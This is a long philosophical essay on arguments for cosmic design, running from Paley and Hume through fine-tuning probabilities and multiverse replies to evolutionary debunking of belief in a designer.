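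Paley held that we could still conclude a watch had a maker even if nobody had ever seen one made and the watch sometimes went wrong. If watches produced other watches, he thought, tracing each one back to an earlier one would never explain why its parts suited their purpose, however long the line. He then argued that living things show the same signs of a maker. A fish's lens, for example, is rounder than a land animal's, as it must be to focus light coming through water.

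Darwin's theory explains the fish's lens without a maker. In Paley's example, each watch is a faithful copy of the last, so the copying does not explain why the parts fit together. If the copies varied, and those that kept better time left more copies, this process could explain the fit over many generations. But this explanation works only for things that reproduce, so it does not extend to the universe as a whole or to the laws of physics.

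The Scottish philosopher David Hume had raised a more general objection in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, more than 20 years before Paley's book. One character, Cleanthes, compares the world to a great machine made up of smaller machines and infers that its author has something like a human mind. Another, Philo, replies that we infer a builder from a house because we have experience of builders making houses. He argues that the universe is much less like a house than one house is like another, and that it is the only universe we know. To infer its cause from experience, he says, we would need experience of the origin of worlds.

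Cleanthes answers that the same demand would have ruled out the discovery that the Earth moves, since nobody had seen other earths moving. Philo replies that astronomers had seen them, because the Moon and Venus are other earths in the relevant sense. Cleanthes's next example is better. If a voice from the clouds gave every nation good advice at once, each in its own language, everyone would attribute it to an intelligent being, although nobody had ever heard anything like it.

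Cleanthes is right about the voice, but it is a much easier case than the universe. Listeners would recognise their own languages, which they have only known minds to use, and would understand why someone might give advice. Paley's point about the watch has the same limit. When divers found a geared bronze device, now called the Antikythera mechanism, in an ancient shipwreck in 1901, nobody doubted that people had made it, although no one alive had seen one made. But scholars already knew about gears, bronze and metalworkers. We can infer a maker for an unfamiliar kind of thing, but only if we have experience of something relevantly similar.

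Philo also shows that a single case rules out few explanations. The world resembles a plant or an animal more than a watch, he says, so perhaps it grew from a seed, and comets are the seeds of new worlds. On a planet of spiders, it would seem obvious that a spider had spun the universe. Even a designed world might be the work of a committee, or of an infant god who abandoned a clumsy first attempt. An orderly divine mind would need explaining as much as an orderly world does, so it may be simpler to suppose that matter is orderly by nature.

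At the end of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Philo grants that the source of order in the universe probably bears some remote analogy to the human mind. He says it may also bear one to the rotting of a turnip. Scholars still argue about how much Philo, or Hume, meant to concede.

### The argument as odds

Paley argued for a creator from astronomy as well as from living things. In his chapter *Astronomy* (reissued 2010), he first admitted that the sky is not the best place to look for proof, because design shows in the way parts fit together, and the stars look like mere points of light. But he argued that gravity could have varied with distance in infinitely many ways, and that very few of them would keep planets in stable orbits. He wrote that if the possible laws filled a mile, the suitable ones would take up less than an inch.

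That is an early version of the fine-tuning argument. Modern versions start from fine-tuning, the claim that life would be impossible if some physical constants or initial conditions of the universe had been slightly different. The constants are numbers that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory, such as the strength of the nuclear forces. The initial conditions include the density of matter. Proponents add that a universe that permits life would be very unlikely without a designer, and much less unlikely with one.

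Its best formulation compares the two hypotheses and doesn't claim to prove either. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A if B is true. Then the odds on a designer, after taking the evidence into account, are

prior odds × P(life-permitting universe | designer) / P(life-permitting universe | no designer)

Suppose someone thinks a designer very unlikely, with starting odds of 1 to 1,000, and a universe without a designer has a one in a million chance of permitting life. If a designer would make a life-permitting universe with probability 0.1, dividing 0.1 by 0.000001 shows that such a universe is 100,000 times as likely with a designer as without one. Multiplying by the starting odds gives 100 to 1 in favour of a designer. If the probability that a designer would make such a universe is only 0.00001, the ratio is 10 and the odds are 100 to 1 against. The odds are even when that probability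 is 0.001.

The two calculations use the same physics and differ only in their estimate of what the designer would do, which is a claim about a mind. Anyone who puts the figure at 0.1 is using theory of mind to judge that a being able to make universes, whom nobody has met, would have a fair chance of wanting one with life in it and of getting it by setting constants.

Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, uses a card game to explain why the argument needs this claim. If a poker dealer deals himself three royal flushes in a row, the other players will suspect cheating, because cheats want good hands and royal flushes are the best in the game. The improbability of the hands isn't enough to explain the suspicion, since any particular series of three hands is equally improbable. Someone who knew nothing about poker, or about what people want from it, would have no reason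 to suspect anything.

Defenders reply that the real odds are far longer than one in a million. The physicist Luke Barnes puts the probability of a life-permitting universe without a designer at 1 in 10¹³⁶. If the prior odds of a designer were 1 to 1,000, one would then be more likely than not to exist, unless the chance that a designer would make such a universe was below 1 in 10¹³³. The philosophers John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs think it absurd to be that sure that a designer would have no interest in life.

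But even if a universe that permits life is very unlikely by chance, it isn't necessarily more likely with a designer. Someone who wins a fair lottery had a tiny chance of winning, and we have no reason to think that God was any more likely to pick that ticket. Defenders of the design argument need some reason to think that a designer would favour life.

### What would a designer want?

Some philosophers doubt that we can read intentions into the early universe, a doubt known as the divine psychology objection. Graham Oppy writes that the bare idea of an intelligent designer gives us little reason to expect any particular kind of universe. Jan Narveson similarly argues that a super-creator could have made any universe. Such a being might prefer a universe with a single iron atom. Philip Goff points out that any set of constants is "fine-tuned" for something. For example, a different strength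 of the strong nuclear force might be the only one that gives exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons.

Neil Manson adds that an all-powerful designer has too many options for us to estimate the chance that it would choose this one. God could have made minds without bodies, or kept creatures alive by miracle under unsuitable laws. Neil Sinhababu suggests that God could have let two electrons fall in love. None of these would have needed finely tuned constants.

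Taken to the limit, this scepticism would dismiss even spectacular evidence for God. Hawthorne and Isaacs ask us to imagine such evidence, and Donahue's examples include stars that rearrange themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed. It would be foolish to object that nobody knows whether God likes writing in stars. Donahue agrees that we can't be wholly ignorant of what a god might do, but he points out that this doesn't show that a god would probably make life. Like Hume's voice in the clouds, the stars would also be better evidence of intention than the constants are, because a creed is a text in a human language about a particular god, and we know what people use texts for.

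Another response is to include the wish for life in the hypothesis. Jason Waller argues that detectives do this when they suppose that Smith murdered the victim, not merely that Smith did something at the scene. A designer who wants life, and can have it, is certain to make a universe that permits it. But the more specific hypothesis starts with lower odds. In the pessimistic example above, a designer had a 0.00001 chance of wanting life, so the odds on a designer who wants it start at 1/1,000 × 0.00001, or 1 in 100 million. Dividing by the one-in-a-million chance of a life-permitting universe without a designer gives odds of 1 to 100, the same as before.

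The most promising reply appeals to value. Michael Rota argues that the existence of embodied persons is a great good and the existence of three iron atoms is not. If we can see a powerful reason for an agent to do something, and no comparable reason for the alternatives, we should give a fair probability to the agent's doing it. Some philosophers doubt that anything is good independently of what people think. Donahue replies that they can't be certain they are right, and that a small chance of objective value is enough. If the chance that objective value exists is one in a billion, and the chance that a designer would act on it is also one in a billion, the combined chance is 1 in 10¹⁸, which is still vastly greater than 1 in 10¹³⁶.

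Rota's rule works for people because we share most of their reasons and have learned from living among them that they respond to reasons, but applying it to a mind of unknown origin assumes that this mind also cares about what is good. One can define the designer as perfectly good, but this makes the hypothesis more specific and raises the question of suffering. Paul Draper has argued that if the pain in the history of life outweighs the good, a good designer would have had reason not to make this universe. Donahue answers that we can't judge the total value of the universe. If so, we also know less about whether a good designer would want it.

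The other weakness is that Donahue's calculation depends on the chance of life without a designer being 1 in 10¹³⁶. If that chance were one in a million, a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸ with a designer would make the existence of life strong evidence against a designer.

*Fine-Tuning Does Not Imply a Fine Tuner* (Nautilus, 2017), an essay by a believer in God, reverses the argument in another way. It argues that a benevolent God would surely have chosen laws under which life was likely, so if life was unlikely, that counts against him. Similarly, if kidnappers made you play Russian roulette and you survived, then discovered that five of the six chambers were loaded, you should conclude that they were hostile and you were lucky.

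The comparison assumes that the designer left the outcome to chance. A kidnapper who loaded five chambers but turned the empty one into place himself was never going to kill anyone. We can still ask why he would load them at all, and why a designer who could choose any laws would choose ones that needed such exact settings. The essay doesn't conclude that God doesn't exist, because its author doubts that we understand God well enough to predict what he would do.

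### Many universes and the people in them

Life could also be likely without a designer if there are very many universes with different physical constants. Some physicists think that inflation may never stop everywhere, and that it keeps producing separate regions that count as universes. With enough of these universes, some would almost certainly permit life, and only those would contain observers.

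Even a small probability of a multiverse could reverse the odds. Suppose that, if there is no designer, there is a 1 per cent chance of enough universes to make life practically certain somewhere. The probability of life without a designer then rises from one in a million to about 0.01. If the probability of life with a designer is 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities falls from 100,000 to 10, and the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of a designer to 100 to 1 against.

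This works only if other universes make our own evidence more likely, which Goff denies in *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022). He thinks the inference commits the inverse gambler's fallacy, an objection that *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* traces to Ian Hacking and Roger White. You walk into a casino, see someone roll a double six, and infer that many people must be playing. But the roll you saw had a one in 36 chance of being a double six, however many other people were playing. In the same way, other universes make it more likely that *some* universe permits life, but not that this one does.

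Defenders answer that observers can find themselves only in a universe that permits life. Suppose that a doorman lets you into a casino only if someone rolls a double six. Your chance of getting in is one in 36 with a single roll and 94 per cent with 100 rolls, so getting in is good evidence of many rolls. Critics reply that nobody was waiting outside the universes to be let into one with life in it. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, criticises several earlier answers to the charge, but thinks that reasoning about what observers are able to observe can meet it. The dispute depends on whether our evidence is that this particular universe permits life or that observers like us exist, and philosophers have not settled it.

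The fact that we could not have observed a lifeless universe does not by itself explain why ours suits life. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. He could not have noticed if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. If there is only one universe, its suitability for life may need an explanation in the same way. However, *The Argument for God Is Out of Tune* (Nautilus, 2017) points out that we know a lot about marksmen and nothing about how universes usually begin, which is Hume's objection again.

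Physicists could avoid the charge of fallacy by finding evidence, independent of fine-tuning, for a multiverse. Simon Friederich, who has written on the fallacy, is sceptical that they will, and *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) notes that experiments can't reach other universes. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) describes an attempt at an indirect test. If we are typical observers in a multiverse, some theories about what life needs would make our universe a very unlikely place to find ourselves. It would count against the multiverse if biologists found that one of those theories is true. The test depends on knowing how the constants vary from one universe to another and what counts as a typical observer.

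Another theory explains the constants by a kind of natural selection. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, describes Lee Smolin's 1992 proposal that black holes give rise to new universes whose constants differ slightly from those of the parent. Universes that make many black holes would then become the most common, and life would be a by-product of constants that suit black holes. Others have suggested that intelligent beings in an earlier universe helped to set the constants of ours. Philo's comets come close to Smolin's idea, and he also imagined a world-maker who made many bad worlds before improving. However, the brown beetles spread by breeding, and nobody has observed a universe reproduce.

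### An unfinished theory

All these arguments assume that the constants could have been different. Paley's examples show why that is risky. He saw no reason why the luminous body in the solar system should be at the centre, with cold planets around it, and took this arrangement as a sign of choice. Astronomers now explain it by the Sun's mass, which keeps the planets in orbit and makes the Sun's core hot enough for nuclear fusion. Paley also thought that gravity could have weakened with distance in any way. He knew of a theory in which attraction spreads out from a body as light does, which would make the actual law necessary, but he rejected it because he couldn't see how something streaming outwards could pull anything in. Physicists now accept a version of this idea, in which the force falls off with the square of the distance because space has three dimensions.

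By a common estimate, the density of the universe in its first instants had to match a critical value to about one part in 10⁶⁰, or the universe would have collapsed or thinned out before stars could form. Inflation, if it happened, would have brought the density close to that value from a wide range of starting points, so the match would not need a designer to explain it. Some physicists argue, however, that inflation itself needs special conditions to begin. In the *Physics Magazine* poll, only a narrow majority thought that inflation was the best explanation.

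Cosmologists know that their present theory is incomplete, because general relativity, which describes gravity, and quantum theory, which describes particles, are inconsistent in the extreme conditions of the very beginning. A complete theory may therefore fix some of the constants, or show that they vary. The Nautilus essay on Russian roulette treats fine-tuning as a sign that cosmology needs a new theory. But a theory that fixed the constants would not explain why that theory is true of our universe.

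The range of possible values is also a problem. In 2001 Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup pointed out that if the range is infinite and no part of it is favoured, the chance of a constant falling within any finite part is zero. By that reasoning, a universe where life could survive huge changes in the constants would seem as miraculous as one where it could survive only tiny changes. Defenders usually answer by counting only the values at which present theories still make sense, but a figure such as 1 in 10¹³⁶ then depends on those theories.

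Physicists also know little about what life would need in a universe with other laws. *Matrix Multiverses* points out that with different forces we probably couldn't work out even basic chemistry. The usual claims about fine-tuning are stronger when they concern structure in general, because a universe that collapses in a second or contains only thin gas is unlikely to support life of any kind.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) questions the idea that a designer adjusted the constants of physics to allow life. Life has many physical requirements, and there are so few constants to adjust that there might have been no set of values that met them all. On this view, the form of the laws needs explaining more than the values of the constants do. A designer could have chosen the form too, but nobody has a convincing way to count the possible forms, so it is hard to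 assign the probabilities that an argument for design needs.

Afshordi and colleagues also asked what explains the constants. Twenty-six per cent of respondents said the constants are brute facts that need no further explanation, 19.9 per cent chose a multiverse and 8.9 per cent chose intelligent design. The votes show that many physicists reject the choice between God and a multiverse that popular accounts often present, though they don't show who is right.

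### Purpose without a designer

A few philosophers think that the universe has a purpose that nobody gave it. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel, an atheist, argues that physics and natural selection as we know them can't explain how consciousness, reason and value came to exist. He thinks that an adequate theory should make their appearance likely. A designer would make them likely, but Nagel prefers an explanation within nature. He suggests that there may be teleological laws, which would make the steps towards life and mind more probable than ordinary physical laws would, without anyone needing to have intended the result.

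His best argument is that people already accept some laws as basic. If it can be a basic law that masses attract, it is not obvious why it could not be one that matter tends towards minds. Such a law would also avoid the divine psychology objection, because it has no preferences for us to guess.

Critics thought Nagel had not shown that anything was missing. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that something can matter greatly to us and still have been improbable, so a theory that makes consciousness unlikely need not be false. The biologist H. Allen Orr pointed out that bacteria, fungi and plants are also products of evolution, vastly outnumber conscious animals and show no sign of evolving minds. Nagel says little about what the new laws would be. A law that favoured life should leave traces, such as molecules combining into the ingredients of living cells more often than chemistry predicts.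 No chemist has reported such an effect.

In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Goff argues from fine-tuning that the physical constants are as they are because they allow things of value to exist. He rejects the multiverse explanation because he thinks it commits the inverse gambler's fallacy, and he rejects an all-powerful, loving God because of suffering. He considers several other sources of purpose, including laws that aim at value, a designer with limited powers, and a universe that is itself conscious. In the conscious-universe hypothesis, the universe set its own constants in its first 10⁻⁴³ seconds because it recognised that life would be good. This would explain fine-tuning without a mind outside the universe, and it is compatible with suffering because a mind with limited powers might have been unable to prevent it.

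A universe that recognises what is good and acts on it is still an agent with a mind. Goff therefore has to make the same claim as defenders of a designer about what such a mind would want. In Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo tries out the similar idea that the world is an animal and God is its soul. Cleanthes objects that the world has no sense organs and no seat of thought. Goff could reply that consciousness may not need them, but brains are the only things we have good evidence for calling conscious.

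If the purpose comes from laws instead, no mind has to want anything, but it is unclear how a law could favour what is good. When a person helps a stranger because it is good to do so, the goodness makes a difference because the person recognises it, and a law can't recognise anything. Goff could leave value out and say that the laws favour life, but then he would have no reason to expect a law that favours life over one that favours precisely 10⁸⁰ neutrons. As with a designer defined as wanting life, the theory would predict the evidence perfectly only because he had written the evidence into it, so it should start with a correspondingly lower probability.

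## Does a psychological explanation of belief in design show that it is false?

The evidence from the early universe does not settle whether anyone intended the universe. Some writers instead address the question by explaining why people believe in a designer.

Suppose everyone in a fishing village expects a storm because the barometer on the quay points to "stormy". A mechanic then finds that the needle jammed there a year ago. His discovery explains why the villagers expect a storm and removes their reason for expecting one, but it doesn't show that the weather will be fine. That would take evidence about the weather, such as a satellite picture of clear skies.

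Psychologists may be able to explain why belief in design is common, and perhaps to remove some people's justification for it. Their explanation can't show that the belief is false, because people could believe in a designer for bad reasons even if one existed.

Judging whether a belief is true by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. *Does Cognitive Science of Religion Undermine Religious Belief?* quotes a writer who thinks that if people are "hard-wired" to believe in spirits, there is no God, soul or afterlife. More careful critics use a debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification because its cause has no connection with its truth. *Debunking Arguments* points out that such an argument challenges the belief's justification and makes no claim about whether the belief is true.

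### Hume's two questions

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Hume was one of the first philosophers to study religion systematically as a natural phenomenon. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), he separated the question of whether religion has a foundation in reason from the question of its origin in human nature. He called the question about reason more important but said that its answer was obvious, because the whole of nature points to an intelligent author. The rest of the book is about religion's origin in human nature.

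Hume thought that the earliest religions had many gods, and that people did not come to believe in them by admiring the order of nature. Someone struggling to find food has no time for that. If asked where an animal came from, he will say from its parents, and he loses interest after a few generations. Hume argued that if people had reasoned from nature's order, they would have inferred a single god, since everything seems to follow one plan. Instead, they noticed that storms ruin the crops that the sun has ripened, and that a nation may win on land and lose at sea. Such events suggest several gods with conflicting aims. Frightened people looked for the causes of their misfortunes, could not find them, and imagined minds like their own, out of the same habit that makes people see faces in the moon.

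Parts of this history now look doubtful. De Cruz (2015), in *The Relevance of Hume's Natural History of Religion for Cognitive Science*, notes that ancestor worship and shamanism are probably older than belief in many gods. She also explains that the history could still threaten belief because, on Hume's account, ordinary people came to believe in one God by flattering a favourite god more and more. They would have believed the same thing if God did not exist, so if they were right, it was by luck.

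Hume aimed this explanation at popular religion and exempted the argument from design, though many readers doubt he meant the exemption because he later attacked that argument in the *Dialogues*. Modern debunkers also try to explain the impression of design itself.

### The argument in steps

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, use a general form of the argument that they take from the philosopher Guy Kahane. Something explains a person's belief, that thing is "off-track", meaning that it produces beliefs without regard to their truth, and so the belief has no justification. Intuitive teleology is the readiness to accept explanations by purpose without reflection. Applied to it, the argument runs:

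1. Intuitive teleology leads people to believe that somebody designed nature.
2. It would lead them to believe this whether or not there was a designer.
3. An intuition that people would have either way gives no support to what it suggests.
4. So intuitive teleology gives no support to belief in a designer.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, since a barometer needle that points to "stormy" whatever the weather is no evidence of a storm. The dispute is over the first two premises.

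The experiments only partly support premise 1. De Cruz and De Smedt (2010) point out in *Paley's iPod* that the Alzheimer's patients who preferred explanations by purpose were no more likely than healthy people to appeal to God. When researchers asked Dutch schoolchildren where species came from, only about 10 per cent mentioned God or intelligent design. Others thought that animals had always existed or had arisen spontaneously. Most American children in a comparable study named a creator. Dutch and American children presumably see much the same purposes in animals, so the difference probably comes from what adults tell them.

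Adults also see purposes without a designer. De Smedt and De Cruz (2020), in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?*, describe research in which half of the atheists and three-quarters of the believers explained important events in their own lives by a purpose. For example, someone might say that she failed an exam to learn that failing wasn't the end of the world.

Premise 1 is therefore safer in a weaker form, that seeing purposes makes people more inclined to accept a designer when somebody suggests one. In that case much of the belief comes from parents, teachers and books, and a debunker has to show that they are unreliable too. Sometimes this is easy. A villager who heard about the storm from a neighbour has no better evidence than the neighbour, who may have read the jammed barometer, and a child whose parents relied on the same intuition has no better evidence than they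 did. But some of the people who pass on the belief may have had better reasons.

Premise 2 seems well supported, since children see purposes in pointy rocks and adults under time pressure see them in earthworms' tunnels. De Smedt and De Cruz object that psychologists who call these judgments mistakes assume that nobody intended the purposes. A believer who thinks that a mountain is there to remind us of God's majesty is not wrong given her own beliefs, and no experiment could show that she is. They suggest replacing Kelemen's word "promiscuous", which implies an error, with "broad-scope". They add that the physical answer in Kelemen's study of rocks, that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, is also wrong.

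They are right that a debunker can't count belief in a designer as one of the intuition's errors and then use those errors to discredit that belief. But some of its other errors are errors whether or not God exists, such as thinking that giraffes' necks grew because giraffes needed them to. These errors only give a reason for caution, because an intuition that misleads people about giraffes could still be right about the universe.

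Studies of how people recognise design bear more directly on premise 2. De Cruz and De Smedt describe one in which two-year-olds saw a paint stain that looked vaguely like a bear. The children called it "a bear" if they had heard that somebody painted it on purpose, but not if they had heard that somebody kicked over the paint. In another, adults were more willing to call a strip of cloth with holes in it a belt if a person had cut the holes carefully than if a machine had made them by accident. De Cruz and De Smedt conclude that people judge whether something is an artefact largely from what they already know about its origin. Appearance must matter too, since a watch is less ambiguous than a stain. But if people need such background knowledge even to judge a strip of cloth, their impression that somebody designed the universe is unlikely to be a response to design, because they have no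 such knowledge of its origin.

A believer can also reject premise 2 by saying that without a designer there would be no mountains, and nobody to wonder about them. The debunker can restate the premise as the claim that, given that there are mountains and people, people would tend to see purposes in mountains even without a designer. Why there are any people at all is a different question, and its answer does not depend on how nature seems to us.

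### Could a designer have worked through the habit?

Justin Barrett, who proposed that evolution gave people an oversensitive agent detector, is a Christian and does not think that such explanations undermine his faith. As Richmond summarises his reply in *Justin L. Barrett, Why Would Anyone Believe in God?*, if God created nature and our minds, belief in God can have natural causes and still be reasonable, just as our belief that other people have feelings can come from a natural tendency without being suspect. Hume similarly wrote that the tendency to believe in an unseen intelligence might be a "mark or stamp" that the divine workman had left on his work.

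Barrett's reply shows that belief in God is compatible with the psychological explanation, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe. If a village barometer is stuck at "stormy", someone who knew a storm was coming might have jammed it there as a warning, but the villagers have no reason to think so unless they have other evidence of a storm. Similarly, a person who believes in God on other grounds can accept that God gave people the intuition of design, but a person who believes only because of that intuition can't cite God as a reason to trust it.

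The comparison with other people's feelings is better than it may look. Other people, unlike nature, can correct our guesses about their minds, but no reply can prove that someone is in pain. Still, we have another reason to believe that others feel pain, since they have bodies like ours and behave as we do when we are in pain.

In *Darwin and the Problem of Natural Nonbelief*, Marsh (2013) challenges Barrett's reply with two questions. If God designed the human mind to know him, why did people take so long to form the idea of one God? And why would God create living things by evolution, when its discovery would predictably lead many people to stop believing? These questions are awkward for anyone who thinks God wanted everybody to believe, but a designer who didn't mind whether people believed would have no reason to act differently.

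### Would the same argument undermine science?

According to Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken?*, an argument that debunks religion would also debunk science and common sense, including the belief that one has hands. Natural selection favours beliefs that help animals to leave offspring, whether or not they are true. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga concluded that people who think their minds evolved without God have no reason to trust any of their beliefs.

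Wilkins and Griffiths answer that usefulness and truth are not competing explanations of why selection favoured a belief. Some frogs signal by waving a brightly coloured foot. A biologist can ask whether selection favoured this because it is silent, and so does not attract predators, or because other frogs can notice it beside a noisy stream. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured it for being noticeable or for helping frogs to reproduce, because it helped them reproduce by being noticeable. Likewise, beliefs about food, cliffs and predators help an animal by being true. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, and it's hard to see what could make up for that except getting things right. Brains still make mistakes, because accuracy uses energy that the body needs elsewhere and because avoiding every miss means accepting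 some false alarms.

Wilkins and Griffiths call a link between a belief's truth and its evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle in 312 that Christians said the emperor Constantine won because his faith was true. Common sense has such a link, since people who misjudge where a cliff ends tend to die. Science has an indirect one, because people use ordinary observation and reasoning to check its methods. Religion has none, they argue, because no leading theory of its evolution says that believers had more children *because their gods existed*.

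That last point proves less than it seems to, because scientists leave gods out of their explanations as a matter of method and would do so even if gods existed. The test also doesn't show that reasoning about causes is reliable and reasoning about purposes is not, since misjudging what a spear was for, or what a rival was after, also harmed people. But our ancestors' survival never depended on being right about whether the universe as a whole has a cause, so an atheist's hunch that it needs none is as suspect as a believer's hunch that it must have a maker.

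We can still reason about things evolution did not prepare us to understand, as physicists do with subatomic particles, and theologians can claim to do the same. Wilkins and Griffiths accept this, writing that "debunking is not disproving" and that independent reasons for religious belief keep whatever force they have. But theologians can seldom use experiments to find errors in their arguments about a designer, as physicists can with their theories.

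### Arguments that don't start from the feeling

De Cruz imagines a woman called Catherine who believes in God because of a complicated fine-tuning argument, which she can follow only because she knows physics and probability theory. If the argument is sound, Catherine seems to know that God exists, whether or not children say that clouds are for raining.

However, such arguments usually rely on ordinary intuitions. De Cruz and De Smedt show in *Intuitions and Arguments* that the premises draw on expectations, developed early in childhood, about how causes work and how to recognise design. Psychology may be relevant to the premises that rely on these expectations, so we have to examine each premise separately.

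In their earlier paper, De Cruz and De Smedt work through an example from the Roman writer Cicero, who said that anyone who thought colliding atoms had made the world might as well believe that letters thrown on the ground could spell out the *Annales*, a long poem by Ennius. About 7,000 characters of the poem survive, and Cicero's alphabet had 21 letters, so the chance of getting them all right at random is 1 in 21⁷⁰⁰⁰. Cicero was right that chance alone doesn't produce such order. But if someone tries the letters in turn for each place and keeps every correct one, the surviving text takes at most 21 × 7,000 = 147,000 tries. Natural selection also keeps what works, although it has no finished text to copy. Cicero's argument therefore fails for living things because it leaves out selection as an alternative to chance and design. Biologists found this alternative by studying living things.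 A psychological explanation of why Cicero found his conclusion attractive would not have revealed it.

De Cruz and De Smedt also use probability to explain why people who see the same order in nature disagree about a designer. People treat a surprising match as a coincidence if they think the alternative explanation is very unlikely, and as evidence once the match is strong enough to outweigh those doubts. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener decided that the continents had once been joined because he saw that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that their rock layers match. Similarly, people who already think a designer fairly likely take nature's order as evidence of one, while others take it as a coincidence or look for a natural cause. De Cruz and De Smedt conclude that both sides can be rational.

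Whether a psychological explanation weakens the case for design depends on why a person thought a designer likely in the first place. Suppose someone initially thinks a designer is likely only because nature has always looked designed to him. If he then cites nature's order as further evidence, he counts the same impression twice. Psychologists can help him notice this.

### Kant's guide to inquiry

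De Smedt and De Cruz think that Immanuel Kant offers a better account of intuitive teleology than the view that it is simply a mistake. In his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant argued that people can't help thinking of living things in terms of purposes. A tree, for example, produces its leaves and also depends on them, since it dies if they are repeatedly stripped off. The parts of a watch serve one another in a similar way, but no watch produces another watch. Kant held that we may use the idea of purpose to guide our study of living things, which he called a regulative use, but may not treat it as knowledge of how they came to exist.

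Traffic noise drives scrub jays out of pine woods in California, and the pines then do badly because the jays bury pine seeds to eat later and forget some of them. A biologist who asks what the jays do for the trees will find this connection. She would be wrong only if she concluded that jays exist in order to plant pines.

Kant thought people make a larger mistake when they apply such guides to the world as a whole. Because we have to look for a cause of each event we investigate, we suppose that the universe must have one too. Kant called this kind of error transcendental illusion, which means mistaking a demand of our own thinking for a feature of things. He thought it persists even when we understand it, just as the moon looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer.

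Kant's proposal explains how one habit can be both useful and misleading. But nobody can measure the purpose of the universe the way an astronomer can measure the moon and find that its size hasn't changed, so Kant had grounds at most for saying that we can't know whether the universe has a purpose. He based that claim on a general theory of the limits of knowledge, which experiments with children neither support nor refute. He may also have misjudged those limits. He thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that nobody had intended, but many biologists think Darwin did much of what Kant ruled out.

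It is also unclear whether people can avoid seeing purposes. Education reduces the habit, and the results from the students in Beijing fit better with the view that knowledge replaces it than with the view that people still see purposes and suppress the impression.

### Does unbelief have causes too?

Someone who debunks belief by its causes also has to ask whether the causes of unbelief have any connection to the truth. De Cruz reports Barrett's view that atheism is rare because it takes mental effort and special conditions, such as a scientific education. Czechs and Slovaks were much more likely to believe in God if they lived among church members, so many unbelievers may owe their view to their neighbours, who would have this influence whether or not there was a designer. Someone who is sure there is no designer only because everyone they know finds the idea silly is open to the same debunking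 argument as a believer who relies on an intuition.

Education can justify giving up some beliefs in design without justifying giving up all of them. A student who learns how rain forms has a good reason to stop saying that it falls so that plants can drink. But she has learned nothing about whether the universe has a designer, and if she gives up that belief because her teachers have, her new view is no better founded than her old one.

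We can't judge whether unbelief is correct by the effort it may require. People need some effort to believe that the Earth moves and none to believe that their friends have minds, and both beliefs are true. An unbeliever who has weighed the arguments for a designer and found them weak is in a better position than one who disbelieves because his neighbours do, because others can check his reasoning, as they can check Catherine's.

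### How much should the feeling count?

The formula for the odds on a designer can show how much psychology should change someone's mind. Here the evidence is a feeling:

new odds = prior odds × P(feeling | designer) / P(feeling | no designer)

Suppose a woman looks at the night sky and feels that somebody must have arranged it. Before that, she thought the odds that there was a designer were 1 to 2. She thinks the feeling is four times as likely if there is a designer as if there isn't, so her odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

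She then reads that people recognise goals from infancy and tend to see a purpose in things that fit together well. She decides that she would have had an 80 per cent chance of the feeling without a designer. Even if a designer would have been certain to give her the feeling, the ratio can't be more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, so her odds are now at most 1.25 to 2, a probability of 38 per cent. The feeling has lost nearly all its weight as evidence, but the discovery doesn't take her odds below the 1 to 2 she started from unless she thinks the feeling less likely with a designer than without one.

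No experiment has measured the 80 per cent figure, and the evidence that many people see purposes without inferring a maker suggests a lower one. At 25 per cent, the ratio could still be as high as four. The debunking argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that people would have the feeling anyway.

If the woman also has a separate argument for a designer that multiplies the odds by six, she can still use it, whatever psychologists have found out about the feeling. But she should check that the factor of six doesn't depend on the feeling too. It would if her only reason for thinking that a designer would want life were that a universe without a purpose seems wrong to her.
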